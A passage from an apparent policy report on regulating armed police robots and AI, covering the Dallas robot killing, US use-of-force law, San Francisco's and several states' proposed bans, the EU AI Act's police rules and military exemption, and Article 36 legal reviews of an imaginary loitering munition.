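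The most senior officer in the force made the decision, and he had good information. Unlike the soldiers in Gibraltar, the Dallas police had correctly identified their target, and he was armed. But they had no rule written in advance about when a robot may be used to kill, who may order it, or what officers must try first.

In January 2018 a Dallas County grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious criminal charges, declined to indict the officers involved. Grand juries meet in secret and do not give reasons, so the decision offers no guidance for later cases.

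It is harder to say whether the killing was a last resort. Brown argued that the other options would have put his officers in grave danger. That is a strong reason not to storm the corridor, but much of the danger would have arisen only if officers advanced, so it is a weaker reason not to wait. Waiting had risks too, since Johnson had a rifle and the police could not know that his bombs did not exist. But killing him would not have stopped a bomb on a timer, and it ended any chance of learning from him where any bombs were.

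Police can also use a robot to deliver something other than explosives, or to take a weapon away. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari report in *Regulating Police Robots* that Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies used one to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker the same year. That might not have worked on Johnson, who was alert and shooting. But a police force that had thought about robots beforehand would have had more than twenty minutes to consider the alternatives.

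### What the Constitution requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and the Supreme Court treats shooting a suspect as a seizure. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer had shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old burglary suspect, as he climbed a fence to escape. The officer was fairly sure the boy was unarmed. The Court held that police may use deadly force to stop an escape only if it is necessary and they have good reason to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or others. They must also give a warning where feasible.

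*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test for police use of force. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, had hurried in and out of a shop looking for orange juice to treat an insulin reaction. An officer found this suspicious and stopped him, and police injured him while holding him. Under the test, courts ask whether the force was objectively reasonable, given the seriousness of the suspected crime, whether the person was an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. Judges must take the view of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for the "split-second judgments" that police often make.

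Johnson's killing would probably pass both tests, since he had murdered five people and was still armed. But a robot removes much of the reason for the allowance in *Graham*, because its operator is not on the scene and may have minutes or hours to decide, so a court could fairly expect more of him. However, he sees only what the camera shows, and his lawyer would point to that. The Supreme Court has not said how the test applies to someone using force remotely.

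In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that judges assessing an officer's use of force must consider all the circumstances, including earlier events that help explain how a reasonable officer would have seen the situation. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive away, Felix stepped onto the doorsill of the moving car and began firing into it two seconds later, killing him. The lower courts had ruled for Felix under a "moment of threat" rule, which the Supreme Court rejected. They had looked only at those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to the car and plainly in danger.

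The Court did not decide whether a judge may hold it against an officer that he helped create the danger, as Felix arguably did by stepping onto the car. That could be the central question in a Dallas case. A court would now consider the two hours of negotiation as well as the moment of detonation, but it is much less clear that the court could hold the police responsible for having no robot policy or for not planning a way to wait.

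Under *City of Los Angeles v. Heller* (1986), an American city is generally not liable for its policies if the officer did not violate anyone's constitutional rights. The European duty to plan, by contrast, can make a state liable even when the officer who fired acted reasonably.

Qualified immunity is another obstacle, even for a family with a good claim. It protects officers sued for damages unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. Only one killing by robot is on record, and no court has issued a judgment on it, so there is little clearly established law for a family to rely on. States can set a stricter standard for deadly force by statute, as California did in 2019. Its officers may use deadly force only when they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend human life or to catch a dangerous person fleeing a violent felony, and the assessment includes the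 officer's own conduct leading up to the use of force.

### San Francisco votes twice

California's Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), which took effect in 2022, requires a local police force to get its elected governing body's approval, by a vote at a public meeting, before it acquires or uses military equipment. The statutory list includes remotely piloted ground vehicles and drones, armed or not, so it covers bomb-disposal robots.

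The force must first write a policy that describes each type of equipment, its cost, its authorised uses, the training it requires and how the public can complain. It must publish the draft at least 30 days before the hearing. The elected body may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative to the equipment would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians, and that the policy will protect the public's rights. It then reviews the policy every year. The police must stop using equipment they already own if the elected body doesn't approve it within 180 days of receiving the policy.

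San Francisco's police had owned robots for years when they submitted their policy, which did not address whether a robot could use force. Aaron Peskin, a member of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, added a sentence forbidding the use of robots as force against any person. The police struck it out and proposed allowing robots as a deadly force option only when "risk of loss of life to members of the public or officers is imminent" and that risk "outweighs any other force option available". Peskin accepted this after concluding that nothing else might work in some situations.

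The second condition makes little sense as written, because a risk cannot outweigh an option. The drafters presumably meant that no other kind of force would deal with the risk as well. Read that way, the rule leaves out waiting and negotiating, since neither is a "force option". Another passage allowed the police to deploy robots during arrests and while carrying out warrants, which gave critics further reason to worry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the proposal "a spectacularly dangerous idea" and asked residents to write to their supervisors.

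On 29 November 2022 the board approved the policy by eight votes to three, after adding two safeguards. Only a few of the most senior officers could authorise deadly force by robot, and only after police had tried other force or de-escalation, or had concluded that these would not subdue the suspect. On paper this was a better procedure than Dallas had in 2016, because it specified who decides and what they must consider first.

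Local ordinances of this kind need a second vote, which is usually a formality. In the week between the two votes, people protested outside City Hall and the plan drew national news coverage. On 6 December the supervisors reversed their decision, barred the police from killing with robots and sent the question back to a committee. In 2026 EFF described San Francisco as the first city to have changed its policy to ban deadly force by robot. Police in Oakland had also sought permission for a robot that could use force, but dropped the request in October 2022, before San Francisco's vote.

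AB 481 required the San Francisco police to put their position in writing, where others could read it and object. It did not dictate the city's decision, and it would have let the first vote stand. Without the statute, a future chief might have settled the question without public review, as Brown did in Dallas. The protection depends on public attention, though, and in a smaller city the same paragraph could pass unnoticed at a routine meeting. A later San Francisco board can also reverse the ban by another vote.

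### The case for keeping the option

San Francisco's police said they had no plan to put guns on robots. They wanted to be able to send in a robot with an explosive charge to breach a fortified building, or to incapacitate or disorient a violent suspect when lives were at risk. The argument for this is simplest in a case like Dallas, because if officers will have to kill a gunman anyway, sending them in risks their lives without helping him.

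The argument depends mostly on that condition. A commander who must send officers down a corridor under fire has a strong reason to keep negotiating, and having a robot weakens that reason. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, raises the related concern that robots could be dehumanising, because police may be more willing to use force on a figure on a screen than on a person in front of them. It also warns that weapons could misfire and that outsiders could hack the systems. The counterargument is that fear also leads officers to shoot, and a robot operator has less to fear. Both effects are plausible, and one killing in ten years is too little evidence to tell which is stronger.

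Civil liberties groups also expect the exception to grow. EFF calls this mission creep and points to Predator drones, built for the military, that flew over protests. Police drones have quickly become routine. Chula Vista, a Californian city, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, and Isaacs and colleagues report that the drones had answered more than 16,000 calls by the time of writing. This shows how fast a machine can spread once police find it useful, but it is weaker evidence that police will go on to arm such machines, since Dallas did not lead other forces to start killing with robots.

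The Policing Project suggests that supporters of armed robots should want rules too. If a police force arms a robot without rules and the result is a disaster, the public may turn against all police robots, including those that search for missing people. San Francisco's police took roughly this risk in 2022.

### How the state bills differ

Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed AB 2681, a statewide bill to restrict armed robots, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, by the law firm Mintz, he thought the bill would rule out potentially beneficial police uses and prevent police from using robotic force in some circumstances. The veto left decisions about armed robots to city councils and county boards under AB 481.

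The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), usually called H.5444, has gone further than any other bill since then. The House passed it by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. It is aimed mainly at civilians but also binds police. In the debate, Representative Michael Day cited a Tennessee man arrested while preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager who had planned to bomb a Pride event in Phoenix (Young, *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill*, State House News Service).

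Under H.5444, anyone who knowingly makes, sells, possesses or operates a robot with a weapon on it commits a crime, with at least 18 months in custody for a first offence. An earlier version from 2023 proposed fines of $5,000 to $25,000, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. The ban exempts the US Department of Defense, the state's National Guard, and defence contractors working under contract, and the attorney general can grant waivers for some research, teaching and entertainment.

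When someone faces imminent death or serious injury, the police exception in H.5444 allows an armed robot only "for the destruction of property". Police could use one to break a door or blow a hole in a wall, but not to attack the person behind it. Most accounts describe the exception more broadly. Mintz says it covers bomb disposal and "emergency situations involving imminent threats", and Young reported it in similar terms. On that description, Massachusetts police could do what Dallas police did.

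A police department that placed a charge against a wall, as Dallas's did, could get around this restriction by describing the wall as its target. San Francisco's police wanted explosives partly to breach buildings, so the distinction between targeting a building and targeting a person would come up in practice. A court should look at what the officers were trying to do, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding that police may not use the exception to injure anyone.

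Clause (iii), on training, also needs correcting. It allows police to train and test for the uses permitted by "clauses (ii) and (iii)", so it refers to itself. The drafters presumably meant (i) and (ii). As written, the clause covers training to destroy property but not training to dispose of bombs.

Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property or use it for surveillance whenever an officer would need a warrant to do the same. In emergencies where an officer could enter without a warrant, police could send in the robot without one too, so the rule would not have affected Dallas. The warrant clause mentions only robots carrying a weapon or a "disrupter", a device bomb squads use to break up bombs. An ordinary camera drone appears to fall outside it, although Young's report gives the impression that all police drones are covered.

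Each quarter, each police force would have to report every use of an armed robot to the state, giving the time, the target and purpose, the permitted reason and whether the police had a warrant. The state would publish the reports once a year. The reports would not have to include who gave the order, what that person knew or what else the police had tried, which are the facts people would most want after a killing. The state's public safety secretary could require them by regulation. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages or ask a court to order an end to it, and would recover legal fees if they won.

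The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3049* (2025) applies only to police agencies and contains no exceptions. It would bar them from authorising a robot armed with any weapon, any use of a robot that could cause injury, or the use of a robot for surveillance, which the bill defines as any observation or monitoring of civilians. These rules would have prevented the killing in Dallas. Read literally, they would also stop police from using robots in ways that can help them avoid killing, such as sending in an unarmed robot with a camera to see whether a hostage is alive.

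A separate New York bill, S3133, is closer to the Massachusetts model but lets officials use armed robots in the course of their duties, according to BillTrack50's *NY S03133* (2025). Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reports that Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, called the legislation an important step but wanted more done about police use of robots. It also mentions a Montana proposal that would bind local police as well as civilians.

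| | Massachusetts H.5444 | New York S3049 | New York S3133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Everyone, with exceptions | Police agencies | Everyone, with exceptions for officials on duty and defence contractors |
| Police robot armed against a person | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed on official duty |
| Bomb disposal | Allowed | No exception | Allowed on official duty |
| Unarmed robots | May not threaten a crime, harass or restrain anyone | May not risk injury or watch civilians | May not menace or harass anyone |
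| Warrants for police | For armed robots, where an officer would need one | None, because surveillance is forbidden | For private property and surveillance |
| Consequence of a breach | Prison; private lawsuits | None stated | Penalties of $25,000 to $100,000; private lawsuits |

In March 2021, before the state considered the idea, two members of New York City's council introduced a fifteen-line bill to stop the city's police from using or threatening to use an armed robot, according to Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*. It would also have barred any use of a robot that was substantially likely to kill or seriously injure someone, a higher threshold than S3049's potential injury. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model for other governments, but the council did not pass it. A city bill of April 2026 on the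 same subject is called the "Asimov Act", presumably after the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being.

The definitions in H.5444 and S3049 cover both robots steered by a person and robots acting on their own sensors. This is sensible because, as Isaacs and colleagues point out, the same machine may be steered by hand on one task and patrol unsupervised on another. These proposals mostly do not specify who must decide to fire. A flat ban does not need to, but where H.5444 permits an armed robot, it does not require a person to trigger the weapon. San Francisco's short-lived policy at least required a senior officer to authorise the killing.

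### Less-lethal weapons

The Massachusetts and S3049 bans also cover Tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets. San Francisco's does not, which EFF thinks is a mistake. EFF wants cities to ban the use of drones and robots to cause any bodily harm, and to stop buying armed models. Like San Francisco's ban, a 2015 North Dakota law on police drones forbids lethal weapons but does not forbid Tasers.

The argument for allowing less lethal weapons on police robots starts from the human rights principle that police should have such equipment. If a man with a knife is alone in a room, a robot with a Taser might end the standoff without anyone approaching him with a gun. A ban on all robot weapons would remove that option and could, in rare cases, lead officers to shoot instead.

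Civil liberties advocates reply that police would use these weapons much more often than explosives, and with less thought, because the consequences usually look minor, though Tasers and rubber bullets sometimes kill. Distance also makes it harder for officers to see that someone is ill, has not understood an order, or is trying to comply.

Early tests are most likely to happen in schools. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a Taser drone for mass shootings in 2022 and paused the project after a public outcry. Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned to test drones in Georgia and Florida schools in autumn 2026. Its drones swarm around a gunman, crash into him or shoot irritants. EFF objects that the demonstrations mostly show drones hitting stationary mannequins, and that a gunman shooting at a small moving drone may hit people fleeing behind it. These objections are reasons to demand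 realistic tests before any deployment, but they apply less to a slow standoff with one isolated man, where a trained operator has time to watch him and no bystanders are near.

Allowing that limited use would be defensible if the law required an imminent threat of serious harm, a named officer's approval and a public report each time. None of the bills contains such a rule. A legislature that doubts it could make police follow such a rule has a reasonable case for the full ban, though the ban would give up an occasional chance to end a standoff with a Taser.

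### Where the bills stand

Massachusetts had not enacted its ban when the ordinary formal session ended on 31 July 2026, and there is no sign that it has done so since. H.5444 went to the Senate's Ways and Means Committee on 21 May and had moved no further by the end of August, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). The Senate instead put a ban on armed robots into an economic development package, according to a summary from one senator's office in Winchester News' *Sen. Jason Lewis, Mass. Senate pass major economic development legislation* (2026). Senators approved the $575 million package on 24 July, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

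The House had passed a different version of the package, so the two chambers had to negotiate a common text. In earlier years the July deadline would have made that very difficult, but new rules let legislators hold formal sessions later in the year for bills already in negotiation (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). On 17 November thirteen bills were still outstanding, and the House majority leader, Michael Moran, did not expect the legislature to finish them all (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the week of 23 November (Katzen, 2026, *Beacon Hill Roll Call*). Any bill that has not reached Governor Maura Healey by 5 January 2027 expires.

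The package could also pass without the robot ban. The local news site Hoodline reports in *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026) that negotiators removed a similar Senate provision from the 2024 economic bill. That is less likely this time because both chambers have now backed a ban, the House almost unanimously. However, they did so in different bills, and a dispute over taxes or housing could defeat the whole package.

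In New York, S3049 was in the Senate's Codes Committee in April 2025, and its counterpart had gone to the Assembly's Codes Committee in March. Senators sent S3133 to the Consumer Protection Committee in January 2026. Both bills are some way from a vote of the full chamber. California's AB 2681 is dead unless a legislator reintroduces it. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for EFF on 30 November, Guariglia (2026) said that no laws protect Americans from police using armed drones and robots. This is overstated, given North Dakota's statute and San Francisco's policy, but it suggests that neither Massachusetts nor New York had just passed a ban.

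Without legislation, police access to armed robots depends largely on what manufacturers are willing to sell. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. Boston Dynamics later testified in favor of the Massachusetts bill. The company has a commercial reason to want such a law, because its pledge does not stop buyers from attaching guns to its robots, and people who have seen a video of an armed robot may not want the unarmed version in their workplace.

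The pledge binds only the companies that signed it, and nobody can sue to enforce it. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, has shown a robot dog with a rifle. Adam Bry, the head of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, said in 2026 that his company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones, and called such restrictions by manufacturers "ultimately misguided". He was talking about military use, but EFF took his remarks as a warning about police use too. A promise by every maker of general-purpose robots would have made no difference in Dallas, where the police used a bomb-disposal robot they already owned and supplied the explosive themselves.

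## The European Union's AI Act: human oversight for police, an exemption for armies

The European Union has a general law on AI, which the United States lacks. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and binds all 27 member states directly. It bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, which places a list of duties on the makers and users of those systems. Some of its strictest rules apply to police use of AI, mostly software that helps police find and assess people. None of these rules is about weapons, so the law-enforcement standard still governs an officer's decision to shoot. Armies are exempt from the Act.

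### What the exemption covers

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this wording. The exemption depends on the purpose of the system, not on who uses it. A private contractor analysing drone footage for an army is exempt, but a soldier using the same software to help police catch a burglar is not.

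If a company sells the same model of face-recognising drone to an army and a police force, the model is not exclusively military, so the company must meet the high-risk duties for it. The police have duties as users, but the army has none. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies this reasoning in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to systems shared by police and intelligence services. The Act's preamble applies it to military systems too.

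The company could instead build a separate military version, which the Act would not cover. If a police force later borrowed one of these drones, the force itself would have to make sure that it complied with the Act. That would be difficult because the force would need records of how the company had trained and tested the software, which the Act would not have required the company to keep.

National security is harder to delimit than defence. The Act covers law enforcement, which includes preventing threats to "public security", but it doesn't cover national security. A government could plausibly describe an operation like the one in Gibraltar as a matter of either. If it chose national security, the Act would not apply, although the law-enforcement standard would still apply to any shooting.

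The government's national security label isn't always final. Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the EU's Court of Justice can examine national security measures that impose obligations on private companies in a field touching EU law. The court has much less say when a state agency acts alone, using software it built itself.

### Live facial recognition

Article 5 forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a suspect in a serious crime, if the crime is on a fixed list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder and armed robbery but not ordinary burglary. Each exception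 applies only in member states that have passed a law adopting it.

A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start scanning first and apply for approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete the results. Nobody may make a decision with an "adverse legal effect" on a person based solely on the system's match. This rule presumably covers a decision to shoot someone, though the phrase better fits an arrest or a charge.

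The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Under Article 26(10), police looking for a particular suspect need approval within 48 hours of starting. They don't need approval to first identify a possible suspect if objective facts link that person to the crime.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Five of them are specific to law enforcement: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim, detecting lies, evaluating evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend, and profiling people during an investigation. Remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their face, gait or voice) is listed under a separate heading. A company can't get a system off the list just by having a person approve its output.

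Article 14, available in its current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, sets out the duties of human oversight. The maker must design the system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Police must assign supervision to people with suitable training and authority.

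The Act's oversight requirement is more concrete than "meaningful human control", and an inspector could check most of it. But it applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't specify how much time the supervisor must have or what evidence the screen must show, so giving an officer ten seconds and a stop button might satisfy it.

As an extra safeguard, police may not act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can lift this requirement for police and border agencies where they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match is most likely to get someone shot during a chase, which is also when police can argue that they have no time for a second check. A legislature could reasonably drop the second check for routine enquiries and keep it whenever armed officers are on their way.

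Under Article 27, a police force must assess the effect on people's rights before it first uses a high-risk system. It must set out how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will supervise, and what happens if things go wrong. The 2026 amendments let the force reuse parts of its data protection assessment. Because the assessment covers a type of use and not each operation, it can't replace the planning that the European Court of Human Rights required in *McCann*. But it could matter in a later case, because a force that had recorded that its software confuses faces in poor light could hardly argue that it didn't know.

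### A drone that follows a wanted man

Suppose police want a man for armed robbery and think he is carrying a pistol. A drone scans a shopping street, matches one face to his custody photograph, follows him and sends his position to an armed team.

| Step | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| The drone scans faces and finds a match | One of the three exceptions, a national law and approval, which can come afterwards in an emergency |
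| Staff check the match | Confirmation by two people, unless the law has lifted the requirement |
| The drone follows him by his face or gait | The same as for the match, if it compares him with stored biometric data |
| The drone follows his red jacket | No high-risk duties if it does only this |
| Software reports a gun in his hand | No high-risk duties if it does only this |
| An officer decides whether to shoot | No rule on force, only the ban on relying solely on the match |

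The maker of this drone would still have these duties if the drone switched to tracking the man's jacket after first matching his face, because the European Commission interprets the Act as treating components that work together for a high-risk purpose as one system. A drone that followed the jacket from the start, based on a witness's description, would fall outside the list of high-risk uses, even though it would be more likely to follow the wrong man.

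The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples for police forces, places software that detects weapons outside both the police and the biometric categories. It also concludes that looking for armed people at a crime scene does not by itself make a drone or robot high-risk, because the aim is to assess the surroundings and not particular individuals. So none of the duties in Article 14 would apply to the station camera that labelled a man "armed, 92% confidence".

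For an armed team, being told that a suspect is armed matters at least as much as being told the suspect's name. In Gibraltar, two people checking the faces would have confirmed all three matches, but the soldiers would still have gone out with false information about the bomb.

### Target recognition for a police weapon

The Act's list of high-risk uses also does not include software that picks out a person for a police weapon to shoot. Whether the high-risk duties apply depends on how the software recognises its target. If it identifies people by their faces, it is a biometric identification system, which is high-risk. If it judges from someone's face or movements that they are about to attack, it may count as emotion recognition, which is also high-risk, because the Act's definition includes inferring "intentions" from biometric data. The Commission's examples leave this unclear, since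 they place software that detects a fighting stance outside the police categories. If the software aims at whoever is holding a gun, it appears to fall outside the list. AI can also become high-risk through EU product-safety law, but the EU's machinery rules exclude weapons.

Oddly, whether the Act treats a system as high-risk can depend on where it is installed. If the imaginary gun that fires at body heat used an AI detector, the detector would probably be high-risk on the border fence, because the European Commission puts thermal imaging that spots people crossing a border at an unauthorised place in the migration category. The same detector would not be high-risk on a prison wall, because detecting that a human is present does not identify anyone, yet prisoners would be in at least as much danger from it as migrants. Complying with the Act would not make the gun lawful in either place,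 since high-risk status imposes duties but does not give permission to use force.

The Commission could close much of this gap without a new law. It can add uses to Annex III within the existing areas, which include law enforcement, if they are as dangerous as those already listed. Target recognition for police weapons would seem to qualify easily. The guidelines can't add a category. They are still a draft, with a final version due by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance company Secure Privacy.

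### When the duties apply

The ban on live facial recognition has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for everything in Annex III to 2 December 2027, so as of December 2026 the Act does not yet require any police force to have two people check a match.

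Systems on the market before December 2027 are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The extra time applies to every machine of the same design, including those sold later. A police force could buy a new drone in 2029 and not have to comply for another year if the maker had sold the first one of that design before December 2027.

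The same amendments banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, but added nothing on weapons.

Companies that break the Article 5 bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own police can be fined. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement of them, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If police shoot someone, a claim under the right to life is likely to be more useful to the family than a complaint under the AI Act.

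### Whether armies should be exempt

The main argument for the exemption is that the EU had little power to do anything else. Its treaties leave national security to each member state and put defence under separate rules that leave most of the control with governments. *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that military AI is subject to public international law, "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force.

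The exemption also has a practical argument behind it, because the Act is largely a product-safety law, enforced by inspectors who check paperwork and can order goods off the market. They would struggle to judge a targeting system, and armies would be reluctant to show them one. The Act also aims to reduce harm to individuals, a goal that is hard to apply to equipment whose lawful purpose includes killing enemy soldiers.

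Critics object that the military exemption leaves the deadliest uses of AI without AI-specific rules. The Act will require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to test its accuracy, keep logs and design it for human oversight, but it places none of these requirements on a company whose software ranks people for an air strike. The law of war still requires armies to verify their targets, but its rules are general and predate the technology. Data protection law fills little of the gap because it has its own national security exclusion, according to the same Verfassungsblog article.

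The critics are right about the gap, but the treaties gave the EU a good reason not to fill it with this Act. The treaties don't explain why member states have not adopted similar duties for their own armies. A defence ministry could order testing, logging and training without revealing military secrets to market inspectors.

The Council of Europe, the 46-country human rights organisation whose court decided *McCann*, drew a similar line in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention covers public authorities, including police, and requires states to assess risks to human rights and provide remedies. It excludes matters of national defence, so it would place no duty on an army choosing targets with AI. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect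 international law, including human rights. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, which had not happened by late 2025.

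## Legal review of a weapon before it is used: a worked example

Armies are exempt from the EU's AI Act, but an older treaty requires most of them to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies whenever a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or a new "means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The article contains no rules specific to AI.

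### What a state must review

Some weapons, such as poison, are unlawful however an army uses them. Most are lawful in some uses and unlawful in others, so a review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Reviewers examine the weapon's normal or expected use. According to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), they don't have to foresee every misuse, because an army could misuse almost any weapon.

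The duty also covers equipment that cannot hurt anyone by itself. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) treats equipment as a means of warfare if it directly affects an army's ability to attack, which includes software that proposes targets but not navigation software. The list in the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) includes sighting equipment, data links and software that processes target data. A "method" is the general way an army uses its weapons, such as sending drones in swarms.

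Reviews should begin while the weapon is still an idea and continue until it enters service. Starting early saves money if the weapon is rejected, and later checks are necessary because the design and the expected use may change. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another government's approval. Legal obligations differ between states, so a state that has joined the ban on anti-personnel mines may have to refuse a weapon that its ally can lawfully use.

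The reviewers must apply all the international law that binds their state, including human rights law. So if the army expects to use the weapon at checkpoints far from any fighting, the reviewers also have to consider the law-enforcement standard. If a state develops a system only for its police, Article 36 doesn't cover it until someone decides to use it in war.

### How many states do it

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist that Buchan cites. In 2006 the ICRC had the written procedures of only six countries. SIPRI (2017), a Stockholm peace research institute, described the procedures of nine. Other states may carry out reviews without announcing them, but Buchan thinks many parties probably don't meet the duty to review.

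The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both review weapons. The American programme dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol, and the US government regards it as a matter of policy. Israel calls such reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons. Buchan argues that even these states have a narrower legal duty, which follows from the general obligation to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure that others do. In his view, they must review a weapon before sending it to the battlefield, but need not review it at earlier stages or check it against other branches of law.

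| | United Kingdom | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Treaty | Treaty | Policy |
| Who reviews | Military lawyers at a defence think tank; two sign each review | Defence Legal, the department's lawyers | The top lawyer of the service buying the weapon (as of 2006) |
| What | Weapons, and equipment such as data links and targeting software | Weapons, means and methods | Weapons and weapon systems only |
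| When | At three procurement milestones, and after any change in use or capability | At every formal decision point; before service if new or "materially modified" | Before the first production contract |

The Australian column draws on a Department of Defence staff instruction. American autonomous weapons may also need senior officials' approval under a separate Pentagon directive.

In Britain, one lawyer follows each project from early on and receives the results of trials, including live firing. The team buying the weapon checks that the lawyer has understood the technology, and the lawyer cites the evidence in footnotes to the finished advice. The lawyers are outside the navy, army and air force chains of command, but they work for the ministry that is buying the weapon. In an emergency, they may give their advice orally and write it up afterwards.

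### A loitering munition under review

Suppose an army whose state has joined the Protocol wants to buy a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. It can stay up for two hours. Engineers have trained its software on thousands of pictures of military vehicles, and the munition attacks the first vehicle the software recognises. The crew can watch the video and call off a dive while the radio link holds, but the munition doesn't wait for their approval. This munition is imaginary, and the test figures below are illustrative.

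The ICRC would not call the weapon autonomous if the crew picked out a tank on the video and the munition only locked on to it. But some loitering munitions already in use select their own targets, or have a mode in which they can. Copeland, in *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, cites a March 2021 UN report that mentions the use of a Turkish-made Kargu in Libya.

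The lawyer first asks what the army will use the munition for. "Military vehicles" is too broad an answer, because it includes things that are not always lawful targets. The law protects military ambulances, for example. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stops being one when it returns to its usual route, perhaps a few minutes before the munition dives. The ICRC uses the bus to explain why it wants to confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military objective regardless of how it is being used, although its crew may surrender.

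Next the lawyer looks for a treaty that bans or restricts this kind of weapon, and finds none. The warhead is an ordinary explosive, so doctors already know the injuries it causes. Other rules would apply if the warhead were designed to burn its target.

The lawyer then turns to the general rules, above all the ban on indiscriminate weapons, which are those that an army cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects it cannot limit as the law requires. Whether this weapon falls under the ban depends on how well its software distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones. The manufacturer's brochure lists the software's accuracy as 95 per cent. Under the ICRC's guide, a reviewer should be able to order whatever tests the review needs, so the lawyer asks for separate figures for military and civilian vehicles.

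### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In the tests, the software recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. The risk to civilians depends on the mix of military and civilian traffic, just as the value of the station camera's alarm depended on how many travellers were armed. The lawyer works through two cases of 1,000 vehicles each.

| | Country road | Road near the front |
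|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 20 | 500 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 980 | 500 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 19 | 475 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | About 20 | 10 |
| Civilian share of all flags | About 51% | About 2% |
| Vehicles classified correctly | 97.9% | 96.5% |

The munition attacks the first vehicle it flags. If the vehicles arrive in random order, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is slightly over half on the country road and about one in fifty near the front. But the software classifies a larger share of vehicles correctly on the country road, as the last row shows, because nearly all the vehicles there are civilian and it correctly ignores most of them. A program that never flagged anything would classify 98 per cent of the vehicles on that road correctly.

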